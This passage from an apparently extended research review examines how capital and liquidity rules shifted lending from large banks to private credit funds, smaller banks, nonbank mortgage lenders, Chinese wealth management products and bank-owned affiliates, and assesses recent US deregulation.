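where *Δ* is how much more cheaply the bank can borrow than the fund, and *r* is the rate used to value future income. The first part is the benefit of cheap borrowing, which applies only to the share of the loans that the bank funds with debt. The second part is the tax disadvantage of funding the rest with equity.

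With 20% capital, a 25% tax rate and *r* at 5.57%, a fund competing with a bank that can borrow 1 percentage point more cheaply needs running costs at least 0.43 points a year lower than the bank's. The required gap is 0.03 points if the bank's borrowing advantage is 0.5 points, and 0.87 if it is 1.55. Managers of private credit funds spend about 1.38% of assets a year, so a bank's running costs would have to be between 2% and 63% higher than theirs, depending on its borrowing advantage.

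The researchers think supervision could explain much of this difference, and they call the result "supervisory arbitrage". In June 2024, the 26 US banks with more than $100 billion of assets had 347 unresolved criticisms from supervisors, about two thirds of which concerned governance and controls. The leveraged lending guidance also discouraged banks from making some loans that funds will make. The average debt of a BDC's borrowers is often more than six times EBITDA. At the end of 2024, about 20% of one Goldman Sachs fund's portfolio was in companies for which EBITDA may not be a sensible measure of risk.

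This argument is plausible but partly circular. Nobody has measured how much supervision would add to the cost of these loans. The researchers infer that it must add a lot because banks choose to manage funds. But banks would also choose to manage funds if investors were overpaying in fees, though the available studies of fund returns give little support to the idea that they are.

Capital requirements also matter more in the model than the paper's conclusion suggests. If a bank with a 1-point borrowing advantage needed 10% capital instead of 20%, managing a fund would have to save it 0.71 points a year to be worthwhile, instead of 0.43. Stricter capital rules therefore favor private credit in the model, and the 20% figure comes from the stress test, which is part of those rules. The evidence is strong against the claim that funds grew because they could use less capital than banks, but weaker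 against the claim that capital rules made risky loans less attractive to banks.

An earlier study by Chernenko, Erel and Prilmeier attributed two thirds of nonbank lending to regulatory constraints on banks, according to *Private Credit Markets*, a survey of the research by Zou (2026). Zou considers the tension between this estimate and the capital figures unresolved. The two may be compatible, because the constraints include supervision. Chernenko and colleagues note that the earlier study found companies with negative EBITDA were about 35 percentage points less likely to borrow from banks than from nonbanks. Examiners would probably question a loan to such a company even if the bank had ample capital.

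### How banks responded to losses of capital

In *Bank Lending to Nonbanks*, Krainer, Vaghefi and Wang (2025) tested whether banks that run short of capital lend more to nonbanks. They used the same confidential loan register as Irani and colleagues and compared banks that shared a borrower.

The US version of Basel III in 2012 included unexpected requirements that affected some banks more than others, which let researchers test the effect of capital rules. Irani and colleagues found that the more affected banks sold more of their company loans. Krainer and colleagues found that these banks also shifted lending from ordinary companies toward nonbanks. Nonbanks that could borrow from banks then increased their own lending more than those that could not.

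The other tests used the collapse in oil prices from 2014 to 2016 and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. Banks with many borrowers exposed to these shocks cut credit to other companies but not to nonbanks, and the shift was larger at banks with thin capital buffers. These episodes are less clean tests of capital rules than the Basel III surprise, because they also made companies riskier. That risk alone might lead banks to favor lending to nonbanks, since those loans are well secured. The larger shift at banks with thin buffers suggests that capital mattered too.

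This fits the table of returns above, because a bank short of capital has more reason to choose the loan that needs $2 of capital over the loan that needs $10. But the nonbanks in the study include many firms besides private credit funds, and the register leaves out smaller loans.

Zou cites Federal Reserve data in which the largest US banks' committed credit lines to private credit funds rose from about $8 billion in 2013 to $95 billion in late 2024. The funds had borrowed only $56 billion of this, about 4% of US private credit assets. Foreign banks lend to the funds too, but investors clearly supply most of the money. The low risk weight is therefore a much better explanation for banks' lending to the funds than for the funds' growth.

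Investors also turned to private credit because it paid more than bonds, and interest rates were low for most of 2010 to 2021. Insurers moved money into it, often through affiliated fund managers. In 2018, Congress let BDCs borrow up to $2 for each dollar of equity instead of $1, and their assets roughly doubled over the next five years, from $142 billion to $280 billion. The median BDC still has slightly less debt than equity, so few have used much of the extra room. But under the old limit, a fund with that much debt could have absorbed almost no losses before exceeding it.

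### Does private credit replace bank loans?

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Examining the Relationship Between Bank Lending and Private Credit* (2025) argues that private credit is mostly new lending that banks would not have made. If so, capital rules can't have driven most of it out of banks. Using data on US companies from 2008 to 2023, the paper found that those with private credit loans were more likely to borrow from banks as well. National totals also gave no sign that private credit replaced bank lending or the reverse.

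The Managed Funds Association, a trade group for hedge funds and private credit managers, supported the research. The committee, which takes donations from companies and individuals, warns that regulation of private credit would lack a sound basis if it rested on the idea that the funds replace banks. The association's members would benefit if regulators agreed. (The bank-owned sponsor of Kashyap and colleagues' study had the opposite interest, in showing that rules for banks push lending elsewhere.)

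The main problem with the result is that a company that needs a lot of money may borrow from every lender it can. That would produce a positive link even if each private loan replaced a bank loan. Many companies also get a credit line from a bank and a term loan from a fund. A company that moves its term loan from a bank to a fund but keeps its bank credit line still counts as a bank borrower. The committee's tests on the amounts that companies borrowed from banks help, but they can't show what banks would have lent if private credit had not existed.

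Other research is mixed. In a 2021 survey that the committee describes, fund managers thought about half of their borrowers could not have got a bank loan. Fund managers have an interest in believing this, and the survey did not establish whether regulation had stopped banks from lending. Davydiuk, Marchuk and Rosen found that BDC loans substitute for bank loans, partly in response to stricter bank rules. Private credit probably both replaced bank loans and reached companies that could not get them, with more replacement among the larger companies it now serves. Funds made over 60 loans of $1 billion or more in 2024, compared with six in 2020, and companies that can borrow that much usually have other lenders to choose from.

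### The loosening of US rules since 2025

If bank rules pushed lending out of banks, relaxing them should bring some of it back. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made this case in a May 2026 speech, *When Regulation Reshapes Markets* (Bowman 2026). She said that banks' share of corporate lending had fallen from 48% in 2015 to 29% in 2025, that there was "no mystery" about the cause, and that some requirements had become excessive for the risks involved. She also criticized the rules for treating loans to private credit funds more favorably than loans to creditworthy companies, a point similar to Chernenko and colleagues'.

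Private credit makes up only about 10% of US corporate borrowing, according to the same speech, so it probably can't account for the whole 19-point fall. Federal Reserve staff were also more cautious than Bowman, writing in a memo on the new capital proposals that excessive requirements "may have accelerated" the movement of some activities to nonbanks (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*).

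Regulators have made or proposed several changes:

- **Leverage ratio.** In November 2025, the agencies lowered the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. The change took effect on April 1, 2026, though banks could adopt it from January. According to the law firm Orrick (2025), the agencies expected it to reduce required capital by less than 2% at the parent companies and by more at their bank subsidiaries.
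- **Leveraged lending guidance.** The OCC (2025) and the FDIC withdrew from the 2013 guidance on December 5, 2025, and told banks to follow general principles of sound lending instead. The agencies had never formally submitted the guidance to Congress, although GAO had determined that it counted as a rule, according to American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance*. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent companies of the big banks, had not withdrawn by February 2026.
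- **Stress tests.** On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to average stress test results over two years and to ask for comments on its models and scenarios annually, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported.
- **Basel III and related rules.** In March 2026, regulators proposed new risk weights and a smaller surcharge for the largest banks. On December 1, Bowman told Congress that the rules would be final shortly. Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investor newsletter, gives December 10 as the date of the Federal Reserve's vote.

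The March proposals reversed the direction of policy. The version that regulators proposed in 2023 would have raised requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The staff memo estimates these changes in core capital requirements under the 2026 version:

| Source of the change | Largest banks | Other banks above $100 billion | Smaller banks |
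|---|---|---|---|
| New risk weights and related rules | +1.4% | −6.1% | −7.8% |
| Surcharge for the largest banks | −3.8% | | |
| Counting unrealized gains and losses on securities | | +3.1% | |
| Stress test changes | −2.4% | −2.2% | |
| Total | −4.8% | −5.2% | −7.8% |

These are percentages of the existing requirement. If a large bank must have capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, a 4.8% cut lowers the requirement to 9.52%. By Kashyap and colleagues' estimates, this 0.48-point reduction would lower loan rates by only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points. The average change is too small to bring much lending back to banks.

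The effect on particular loans could be larger. The proposal would cut the risk weight on companies that the bank considers investment grade from 100% to 65%. With a 10% capital requirement, a $100 loan to such a company would need $6.50 of capital instead of $10. On the same estimates, the loan's interest rate could fall by 0.09 to 0.16 points. Kashyap and colleagues thought a bank might lose most of its business with a 0.20-point disadvantage, so a reduction of this size could win some customers back.

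But few of them would come from private credit funds, whose borrowers are mostly well below investment grade. One rating agency assesses about 69% of the companies that BDCs lend to at b− or lower. Loans to these companies would generally keep the 100% weight. Even with a 65% weight, the company loan in the earlier table would return about 32% on capital, well below the 54% on a loan to a fund.

The leverage ratio change could even increase lending to funds. Chernenko and colleagues calculate that these loans return 24.3% on the bank's capital when the leverage ratio requires $5 of capital for each $100 lent, and 29.3% when it requires $4. Regulators wanted the change to encourage banks to trade more government bonds, but it also benefits well-secured loans to private credit funds.

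Withdrawing the leveraged lending guidance matters more for the companies that private credit serves. If the guidance pushed their loans out of banks, its withdrawal should bring some back, especially at banks that the OCC or the FDIC supervises. But Kim and colleagues found that banks responded to the original guidance only after supervisors made their intentions clear, and the withdrawal may work just as slowly. The OCC and the FDIC have left open the possibility of new guidance, and banks whose parent company is supervised by the Federal Reserve may be wary of changing course before the Fed does.

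### Has any lending returned?

Officials made fairly modest predictions about private credit. Bowman expects banks to compete better for creditworthy companies but thinks some riskier lending is better left to funds with stable funding and little debt. BDCs make most of their loans at 4 percentage points or more above the benchmark rate, while large banks make most of theirs at 2 points or less, so their lending overlaps less than their rivalry might suggest. Bowman predicted that the capital changes would provide up to $100 billion to support small-business lending, according to American Banker's *Bowman says capital changes will fuel small-business lending*. Bowman has also said that new mortgage rules could "potentially reverse" the movement of home loans to nonbanks.

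The evidence so far shows no reversal. In February 2026, Bowman told a Senate committee that nonbanks were still increasing their share of total lending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bowman Says Banks Need ‘Flexibility’ to Compete With Non-Banks* (2026). The low risk weight encourages banks to lend to BDCs and other private credit funds, and Bowman said in the May speech that this lending had grown significantly over the past year, even as some funds' investors were withdrawing money.

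That is weak evidence against the officials' predictions, because the main changes had barely begun. By May 2026, the guidance had been gone for five months at two of the three agencies, and the leverage ratio change, which was never meant to revive company lending, had been in force for about five weeks. The new risk weights were still a proposal in early December and would take five years to phase in for the largest banks.

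Better data on banks' loans to funds should help. The Federal Reserve's current reporting code for "Other Financial Vehicles" groups private credit funds with hedge funds and private equity funds, but the Fed plans to make the largest banks report the assets, income and debts of the nonbanks they lend to. Even then, a rise in banks' share of company lending would be hard to interpret, because private credit funds have recently had losses and withdrawals, and banks could take customers from weakened funds without any change in capital rules. Stronger evidence that capital rules mattered would be banks gaining investment-grade borrowers, whose risk weight is due to fall, while riskier companies stayed with the funds.

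## What did liquidity rules move, and where?

When large US banks had to hold more liquid assets, some of their lending moved to smaller banks, and nonbanks gained a bigger share of the mortgage market. The large banks also raised part of the extra cash from government-sponsored lenders, which got it from money market funds. In China, a comparable rule moved savings and lending off banks' books. A liquidity rule creates demand for the assets that satisfy it, so it can make lending more expensive for banks and cheaper for nonbanks.

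### From large banks to small ones

The US version of the LCR covered banks with more than $50 billion of assets. Banks above $250 billion needed a ratio of 100%, and the others 70%. *Liquidity regulation and banks* (Sundaresan and Xiao, 2024) estimated these ratios from 2011 to 2017 balance sheets. The average at covered banks rose from about 95% before 2013, when the Basel Committee issued its revised rule, to about 120% at the end of 2017. These banks added more than $1 trillion of liquid assets.

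A bank that can't easily grow has to hold fewer loans to make room for government bonds. To test whether this happened, the researchers measured how far each of 30 covered banks was from its required liquidity ratio at the end of 2012. A bank with a ratio of 60% and a requirement of 100%, for example, had a gap of 40 points. For each additional 10 points in the gap, a bank's liquid assets grew 3.1 percentage points faster after the rule, and its illiquid assets, mostly loans, grew 0.8 points slower.

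The estimated effect was larger for small-business loans, which banks usually keep. A covered bank with a gap 10 points wider than another's had annual growth in these loans about 10 points lower in the same city and year. This growth varies widely between banks, cities and years, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Jumbo mortgages, which banks also tend to keep, grew 3 to 5 points more slowly, while growth in smaller mortgages did not differ significantly.

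Banks below the $50 billion threshold took over some of this business. Sundaresan and Xiao compared the same small bank's lending in different cities. After the rule, its lending grew about 3 percentage points faster in cities where covered banks' earlier share of small-business loans was 10 percentage points higher. Small banks also became less liquid in markets where that share was higher, with their liquidity ratios falling about 5% for each 10-point difference.

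This is leakage, but to other banks with insured deposits and not to shadow banks. The small banks also had plenty of liquidity to spare, with a median ratio of 181% over the period, compared with 75% at covered banks. Covered banks had around 80% of the sector's assets, so banks as a whole still became more liquid. (Some lending may have left banks entirely. A 2026 paper by Doerr and co-authors links the LCR to the growth of private credit.)

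Stress tests and new leverage rules took effect in the same years. The researchers adjusted for them, but the effects of several rules are hard to separate with only 30 banks. Liquidity rules also do not always reduce lending. Banerjee and Mio found no reduction in lending after Britain tightened its own liquidity rule in 2010. British banks instead cut their short-term borrowing from other financial firms.

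### Why the banks outside the rule expanded

Small banks may simply have picked up borrowers that large banks turned away. Sundaresan and Xiao's model adds another reason. Investors accept a lower return on assets they can treat as cash. Call the difference *p*. A bank saves *p* when it borrows short-term instead of long-term, because its short-term debt is itself a cash-like asset for the lender. But under the rule it must hold a fraction *ρ* of that borrowing in liquid assets, which earn *p* less than loans. Ignoring other costs and the risk of a run, its gain on each dollar of short-term borrowing is

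p − ρ × p = (1 − ρ) × p

A bank outside the rule that chooses to hold no liquid assets gains the full *p*. If *p* is 0.5 percentage points and *ρ* is 40%, the covered bank gains 0.30 points and the other bank 0.50. If covered banks then buy so many government bonds that *p* rises to 0.6, the gains become 0.36 and 0.60. Short-term borrowing is then more attractive for both banks, especially the one outside the rule.

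In a simulation based on US data, the LCR still closed about half the gap in social welfare between having no rule and an ideal one. Raising the required ratio by 10% brought no further improvement, because it displaced more lending and moved more short-term borrowing to banks the rule doesn't cover. The researchers prefer an arrangement that Australia has used, in which banks pay the central bank a fee for a promise of cash and count the promise toward their LCR. Banks then need to hold fewer bonds, and the fee still discourages short-term borrowing. In the simulation, adding this option closed up to 70% of the gap.

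### One dollar through the Federal Home Loan Banks

A bank can also meet the LCR by borrowing to buy liquid assets, without reducing its loans. Large US banks did some of this through the Federal Home Loan Banks, eleven regional lenders established under a 1932 law to support housing. The Home Loan Banks lend to member banks and insurers, mainly against mortgages. They can borrow cheaply because investors assume the government would rescue them.

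Anadu and Baklanova (2017), in *The Intersection of U.S. Money Market Mutual Fund Reforms, Bank Liquidity Requirements*, describe how the money travels:

1. A company moves a dollar from a prime money market fund to a government fund, which can't buy ordinary bank debt but can buy the Home Loan Banks' debt. Over $1 trillion left prime funds in the nine months before stricter rules for them took effect in October 2016.
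2. The government fund uses the dollar to buy a note from the Home Loan Banks.
3. A Home Loan Bank lends the dollar to a large bank for six months and takes mortgages as security.
4. The large bank deposits the dollar at the Federal Reserve, where it counts as a liquid asset.

The large bank still owns its mortgages, and its balance sheet has grown by a dollar. Before the new fund rules, the prime fund could have lent the dollar to the bank directly.

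The LCR favors Home Loan Bank loans because it assumes that at most 25% of those due within 30 days will have to be repaid in a crisis, compared with 100% of commercial paper. After increasing its short-term borrowing, the imaginary bank described earlier has $20 million of liquid assets and expected outflows of $29 million. It then borrows $9 million from a Home Loan Bank and keeps the cash.

| Source of the $9 million | Liquid assets, $ million | Expected outflows, $ million | LCR |
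|---|---|---|---|
| No new borrowing | 20 | 29 | 69% |
| Commercial paper due within 30 days | 29 | 38 | 76% |
| Home Loan Bank loan due within 30 days | 29 | 31.25 | 93% |
| Home Loan Bank loan for six months | 29 | 29 | 100% |

A six-month loan from anyone else would also bring the ratio to 100%, but it would probably cost more.

Sundaresan and Xiao (2019), in *Unintended Consequences of Post-Crisis Liquidity Regulation*, estimated that 20 to 30 cents of each extra dollar of liquid assets came from the Home Loan Banks. Between 2011 and 2014, the eight banks subject to the full LCR increased their liquid assets by 3.6% of total assets relative to exempt banks, and their Home Loan Bank borrowing by 1.3%. When these eight banks borrowed more from the Home Loan Banks, their liquid assets tended to rise, whereas exempt banks that borrowed more tended to make more real estate loans, which is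 closer to what Congress intended the borrowing to fund.

The sample of eight banks is very small, and the paper published in 2024 omits this estimate. But one large bank told federal inspectors that it had increased its borrowing because of the LCR, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

The Milken Institute puts more emphasis on the money market fund reforms, which made Home Loan Bank loans cheaper. But the LCR's effect seems to have come first. Lending to the Home Loan Banks' four largest borrowers rose 158%, to $135 billion, between March 2012 and December 2013, before the SEC adopted the fund reforms. The reforms probably mattered more afterward, when money market funds' holdings of Home Loan Bank debt doubled from $268 billion in January 2014 to $546 billion in July 2017, more than half of all such debt.

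By then the Home Loan Banks somewhat resembled the conduits of 2007. Their short-term notes had an average maturity of 48 days, while about half of their loans to members had terms of more than a year. If the funds stopped buying the notes, the Home Loan Banks might be unable to renew loans to large banks, which would then have to repay the loans out of the liquid assets they were keeping for a crisis. Sundaresan and Xiao call this "phantom liquidity". Anadu and Baklanova consider serious trouble at the Home Loan Banks unlikely, partly because members pledge collateral worth far more than they borrow.

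Money and Banking's *The Federal Home Loan Banks* (2019) points out that the arrangement increases taxpayers' risk by putting an implicit federal guarantee between the funds and the banks. The public bears this risk even if there is no run. Some banks used public support in normal times to meet the LCR, a rule meant to make them less dependent on such support in a crisis.

### How the rule helped nonbank mortgage lenders

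The LCR counts Ginnie Mae bonds, which contain FHA loans, at 100% of their value. It counts Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bonds at 85%, because the government does not explicitly guarantee them. A bank that needs $100 million of liquid assets can buy $100 million of Ginnie Mae bonds or about $118 million of Fannie Mae bonds. *Mortgage Securitization and Shadow Bank Lending* (Gete and Reher, 2020) uses this difference to study how the rule affected nonbanks.

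The announcement of the US liquidity rule in October 2013 lowered the return investors required on Ginnie Mae bonds by an estimated 0.55 percentage points, which raised the bonds' price. If a nonbank can sell a $300,000 FHA loan for $309,000 instead of $306,000, its margin before costs rises from $6,000 to $9,000. The loan is also better collateral, so the lender that provides the nonbank's short-term credit can charge less interest. The nonbank can then accept some applicants it would have refused. A bank that funds its mortgages with deposits and keeps more of the loans gains less from a higher resale price.

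Relative to banks, nonbanks cut their rejection rate for FHA applicants by 2.1 percentage points, or 15%. Comparing zip codes, Gete and Reher found that nonbanks gained more market share where borrowers had relied heavily on both FHA loans and nonbanks in 2013. Total mortgage lending also grew faster in these places, so nonbanks were not just taking customers from banks. Adding up the local effects, Gete and Reher estimate that the rule accounts for 1.2 percentage points, or 22%, of nonbanks' gain in mortgage market share from 2013 to 2015. For FHA loans alone, it accounts for 48% of the gain.

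Two checks support the explanation. The same comparison of zip codes shows no effect for 2011 to 2013, before the rule. Banks that relied on selling their mortgages responded much as nonbanks did, which suggests the resale price mattered more than freedom from bank regulation. The national figures are less certain than the local ones, because a comparison of zip codes can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere.

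There is also some direct evidence that the rule increased banks' demand for these bonds. *Liquidity Regulations, Bank Lending, and Fire-Sale Risk* (Roberts, Sarkar and Shachar, 2018) found that covered banks bought more Ginnie Mae bonds relative to exempt banks, though capital rules for the bonds had not changed. But the increase came from banks with $50 billion to $250 billion of assets. The largest banks, which faced the strictest version of the LCR, showed no significant change.

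In the model by Buchak and colleagues, regulation helps nonbanks by preventing banks from making loans. The LCR instead helped nonbanks by raising the price of what they sold, so they would have gained even if the rule had cost banks nothing. Mortgage defaults rose in the zip codes most exposed to the change, but so did homeownership.

### China's cap on lending

China's main liquidity rule was simpler than the LCR. From 1995, banks could lend no more than 75% of their deposits to nonfinancial borrowers. Regulators barely enforced the cap until 2008. They then began checking banks' ratios at the end of each year, and moved to quarterly checks in late 2009, monthly checks in late 2010, and daily averages in mid-2011.

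The four largest state-owned banks, the Big Four, were well below the cap and lent 62% of their deposits in 2007. Twelve smaller national banks lent 86%. The smaller banks responded to the cap by selling wealth management products, which were short-term savings products that paid more than deposits (Hachem and Song, 2017, *A New Perspective on China's Credit Boom*). If a bank did not formally guarantee the customer's money, it could leave the product off its balance sheet and invest the proceeds through a trust company. Customers generally believed the bank would cover any losses anyway.

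Suppose a small bank has 100 yuan of deposits and 86 yuan of loans. It persuades customers to move 44 yuan of deposits into wealth management products, which take over 44 yuan of its loans. The bank now reports 56 yuan of deposits and 42 yuan of loans, a loan-to-deposit ratio of 75%. Its customers' savings still fund 86 yuan of loans, and it still has 14 yuan of liquid assets.

Chinese banks' off-balance-sheet products grew from almost nothing in 2007 to roughly 16% of GDP in 2014. Small banks had about 64% of the outstanding amount at the end of 2013. Capital rules are an unlikely cause, since the banks had more capital than they needed.

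### Can a liquidity rule cause a credit boom?

Hachem and Song (2016), in *Liquidity Rules and Credit Booms*, argue that enforcing the cap increased total lending. Higher returns on wealth management products drew savings from the Big Four to small banks, which lent out a larger share of the money. At the 2007 ratios, moving 10 yuan from a Big Four bank to a smaller one raises lending by 2.4 yuan.

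The Big Four were also the main commercial lenders in the market where banks borrow cash from one another. In the model, they respond to losing savers by lending less in that market, which makes it riskier for small banks to run short of cash, and by lending more to businesses. The Big Four's loans rose from 62% of deposits in 2007 to about 71% in 2014, almost exactly as the model predicts.

In the 2021 revision of the paper, the researchers set the model to match China in 2007 and then changed only the enforcement of the cap. Lending rose by 6.2% of total savings:

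| Source of the change | Effect on lending, % of savings |
|---|---|
| Big Four lent more of their funds | +4.0 |
| Savings moved to small banks | +2.4 |
| Small banks kept slightly more liquid assets | −0.2 |
| Total | +6.2 |

The actual increase was about 10 points, so the model attributes around 60% of it to the rule. In their 2017 summary, Hachem and Song had put the share at one third and said the government's late-2008 stimulus program had contributed about as much. The large revision shows how much the result depends on the model's design. Enforcement probably contributed substantially to the boom, but 60% is too precise an estimate.

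Interest rates provide some separate evidence for the role of enforcement. When interbank rates rose, the gap between what small and large banks paid on wealth management products tended to widen. The model produces this pattern if enforcement changes, but the opposite pattern if only loan demand changes, as it might under a stimulus program.

In late 2015, China dropped the cap that had originally led banks to offer these products, but the products kept growing because banks and savers were used to them by then. The total outstanding, including guaranteed products, rose from 15 trillion yuan in 2014 to 29 trillion in 2016. In 2018, Chinese regulators told banks to stop promising returns on the products and to value them at market prices, with a transition period until the end of 2021. These changes made savers' losses more visible, and many savers withdrew their money when bond prices fell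 in late 2022.

Hachem and Song see a parallel in New York before the Federal Reserve existed. In 1903, the association through which the city's banks settled payments told trust companies, which took deposits but kept little cash, to hold more cash if they wanted to keep using the system. The trusts gave up access instead and kept growing. Their loans more than tripled between 1897 and 1907, and the panic of 1907 began with a run on one of them, Knickerbocker Trust.

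### Cheaper funding and smaller fire sales

The LCR also did some of what regulators wanted. If it makes banks safer, their uninsured lenders should accept lower interest rates. Aldasoro, Doerr and Zhou (2026), in *Liquidity regulation and bank funding costs*, tested this with records of money market funds' lending to 28 banks from 2011 to 2015. They compared the interest rates each fund charged different banks in the same month, so a change in the fund's own circumstances can't explain the result.

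Borrowing costs fell more for banks that had been further from meeting the LCR. A shortfall one standard deviation larger lowered the interest rate by about 0.025 percentage points, or 8% of the average rate. The reduction was twice as large for loans of more than 30 days as for overnight loans, and the more affected banks shifted toward longer borrowing. Funding costs did not fall similarly for exempt banks with low liquidity.

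This is careful evidence for the reasoning behind the Modigliani–Miller objection, that safer banks can borrow more cheaply. The saving is small, though. The average bank in the study borrowed $22.1 billion from money market funds, so a reduction of 0.025 percentage points saves it about $5.5 million a year. The comparison also leaves out any reduction that all covered banks received equally.

Roberts and colleagues studied the risk of fire sales. When one bank's hurried sales push down prices, other banks that own similar assets take losses and may have to sell too. A bank with more cash and government bonds adds less to this risk. The researchers estimate that covered banks lent $3.54 trillion less between 2013 and 2017 than they would have if they had behaved like exempt banks, which cost them about 6% of their profits. After subtracting the lost interest income, the researchers put the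 benefit of lower fire-sale risk at over $50 billion, about 93% of it from the largest banks.

This calculation covers only the banks subject to the rule. Smaller banks more than made up for the reduction in lending, and Roberts and colleagues found no significant fall in fire-sale risk at the average bank once they included the whole sector. They conclude that the LCR's overall effect on the banking sector was neutral. That may be too pessimistic. If the average gives a small bank the same weight as JPMorgan, it might not reflect an improvement at the few banks whose fire sales would do the most damage.

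## Did the financial system as a whole become safer?

Stricter rules made banks safer and probably made the financial system safer too, though by less than banks' capital ratios suggest. When capital requirements rise, other lenders usually replace only part of the lending that banks give up, and banks hold more capital against the loans they keep. But banks also own nonbank affiliates and lend to funds, so they still bear some of the risk. In 2020 and 2022, central banks also had to buy large amounts of government bonds because nonbank investors were selling them rapidly.

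### How much lending moved

One way to measure leakage is to divide the lending that outsiders add by the lending that covered banks cut. If banks cut lending by £9 billion and outsiders add £3 billion, leakage is one third and total lending falls by £6 billion.

In *Does Macro-Pru Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2012) found that when British regulators raised banks' capital requirements, those banks cut their lending, and UK branches of foreign banks offset roughly one third of the cut. Since Basel I, the regulators had set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank and changed these minimums over time. They applied them to UK-owned banks and to the UK subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to the UK branches of foreign banks, which are legally part of the parent and answer to its home regulator. These branches lent more when requirements rose at the regulated banks in a comparable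 group.

The branches belonged to foreign banks with their own capital requirements, so the leakage was to banks under another country's rules, not to shadow banks. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) later concluded in *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* that making each foreign bank choose between a branch and a subsidiary would not stop this leakage, and that regulators in different countries have to cooperate.

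*From banks to nonbanks* (Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on nonbanks. It covers syndicated loans made from 2000 to 2019 by 5,904 lenders in 22 countries, nearly half of them nonbanks. The paper uses an index of how strictly each country restricted lending, after removing the part that economic conditions could predict, and compares loans from different lenders to the same company in the same quarter. When the index rose by one unit, bank lending fell by about 1.9% and nonbank lending by about 0.3%. Nonbanks gained market share mostly by keeping their lending nearly steady while banks reduced theirs.

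The index covers measures such as limits on credit growth, rules on provisions for bad loans, and stress tests, but not ordinary capital requirements, so it offers only indirect evidence on the effects of those requirements. The results do provide some evidence against the concern that nonbanks take the borrowers banks were right to refuse. On four measures of risk, nonbanks' share rose no more in loans to risky companies than in loans to others. Companies that had borrowed from nonbanks before also invested and hired more after a tightening than other companies did. But their estimated probability of default rose relative to that of other companies, so the extra credit may have left them somewhat weaker.

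Leakage can also be complete. Roberts and colleagues found that smaller US banks more than replaced the lending that large banks gave up under the LCR, and in Hachem and Song's account of China, enforcing the lending cap increased total credit. Both cases involved liquidity rules, and the lenders that expanded were smaller banks with ready access to savers' money. Finance companies and funds usually find it harder to raise money.

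### The loans that stay in banks

A capital requirement also applies to all the loans that stay at banks. Suppose banks have $100 billion of loans, regulators raise the requirement from 8% to 12%, and banks respond by cutting their loans by $9 billion. Suppose also, as the worst case, that outside lenders have no capital.

| | Bank loans, $ billion | Bank capital, $ billion | Outside loans, $ billion | Capital per $100 of all loans |
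|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 8.00 | 0 | $8.00 |
| Leakage of one third | 91 | 10.92 | 3 | $11.60 |
| Complete leakage | 91 | 10.92 | 9 | $10.90 |

Even if outside lenders replace every loan that banks give up, the system ends up with more capital than it had before. A third of all loans would have to move to lenders with no capital before average capital fell back to $8. In practice, outside lenders have capital, and the private credit funds that Chernenko and colleagues studied have far more than banks.

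An average like this leaves out how lenders fund themselves. A well-capitalized lender can still face a run, and Irani and colleagues found that in 2008 borrowers were more likely to lose credit if their lenders' funding was unstable. The table is also accurate only if the banks' new capital is really new and the banks have no stake in the outside lenders. Neither condition holds very well for large US banking groups.

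### Moving capital within a banking group

US banks usually belong to a holding company, which often also owns securities dealers, insurers, investment funds and specialty lenders. These nonbank affiliates hold at least 21% of the groups' assets and 20% of all US nonbank financial assets, according to *The Nonbank Footprint of Banks* (Cetorelli and Prazad, 2024). Both the group as a whole and the bank must meet capital requirements, but most of the affiliates have no bank-style requirement of their own.

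Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $8 million of equity, and regulators raise its equity requirement to $10 million. The bank's parent also owns a consumer lender with $5 million of assets and $3.5 million of equity. The parent could raise the $2 million the bank needs by selling new shares, or the consumer lender could borrow $2 million and pay it to the parent as a dividend to invest in the bank. In the second case, the bank meets its requirement, but the lender's equity falls from 70% of its assets to 30%, and the group as a whole has no more equity than before. US law tightly limits loans between a bank and its affiliates, but it generally leaves the parent free to take dividends from one subsidiary and invest them in another.

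Cetorelli and Kundu (2026), in *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm*, found that US groups did this after the phase-in of Basel III requirements began in 2015. Because the rules applied to every group at once, Cetorelli and Kundu compared groups by the year in which their home state had opened its banking market to other states. Groups from states that opened early had longer to build varied businesses before federal law opened every state in 1994, and they still had more nonbank affiliates decades later.

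A group's banks gained 0.74 percentage points more excess capital (capital above the required minimum) after 2015 for each year earlier that the state had opened up. Early states typically opened up seven years before late ones, so the difference comes to about 5 points. The overall gain was an estimated 5 to 8 points relative to comparable banks without such affiliates. The groups' total equity, assets and lending did not change.

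Holding companies report how much they invest in each type of subsidiary, which makes it possible to trace money within a group. Parents reduced their equity investments in affiliates by slightly more than they increased them in banks, and their total investment in subsidiaries did not change significantly. Affiliates paid higher dividends, banks kept more of their profits, and the groups sold fewer new shares. Groups whose affiliates had little equity to withdraw sold more shares instead, as one would expect if they had no cheaper way to comply.

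The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. At the median, affiliates have 2% of a group's assets and 16% of its equity. In a group with $100 of assets and $10 of equity, moving all $1.60 of the affiliates' equity to the bank would raise the bank's capital ratio by a little over 2 points, assuming $70 of risk-weighted assets. The rest of a 5-point gain would need other sources, probably including the profits that banks kept and their shift toward cash and securities, which lowered their risk-weighted assets.

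The affiliates became weaker. Their equity fell as a share of assets, they expanded consumer lending, and more of their loans became overdue. Here too, the estimates are too large to take literally. For each year earlier that a state deregulated, an affiliate's estimated probability of making a loss rises by 15 percentage points, so a seven-year gap would raise it by an impossible 106 points.

### What rescuing the affiliates might cost

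An affiliate's losses matter to the bank if the parent covers them with money that could have supported the bank. Parents have done this before. During the 2007–2008 crisis, Citigroup took about $49 billion of assets from its structured investment vehicles back onto its own balance sheet.

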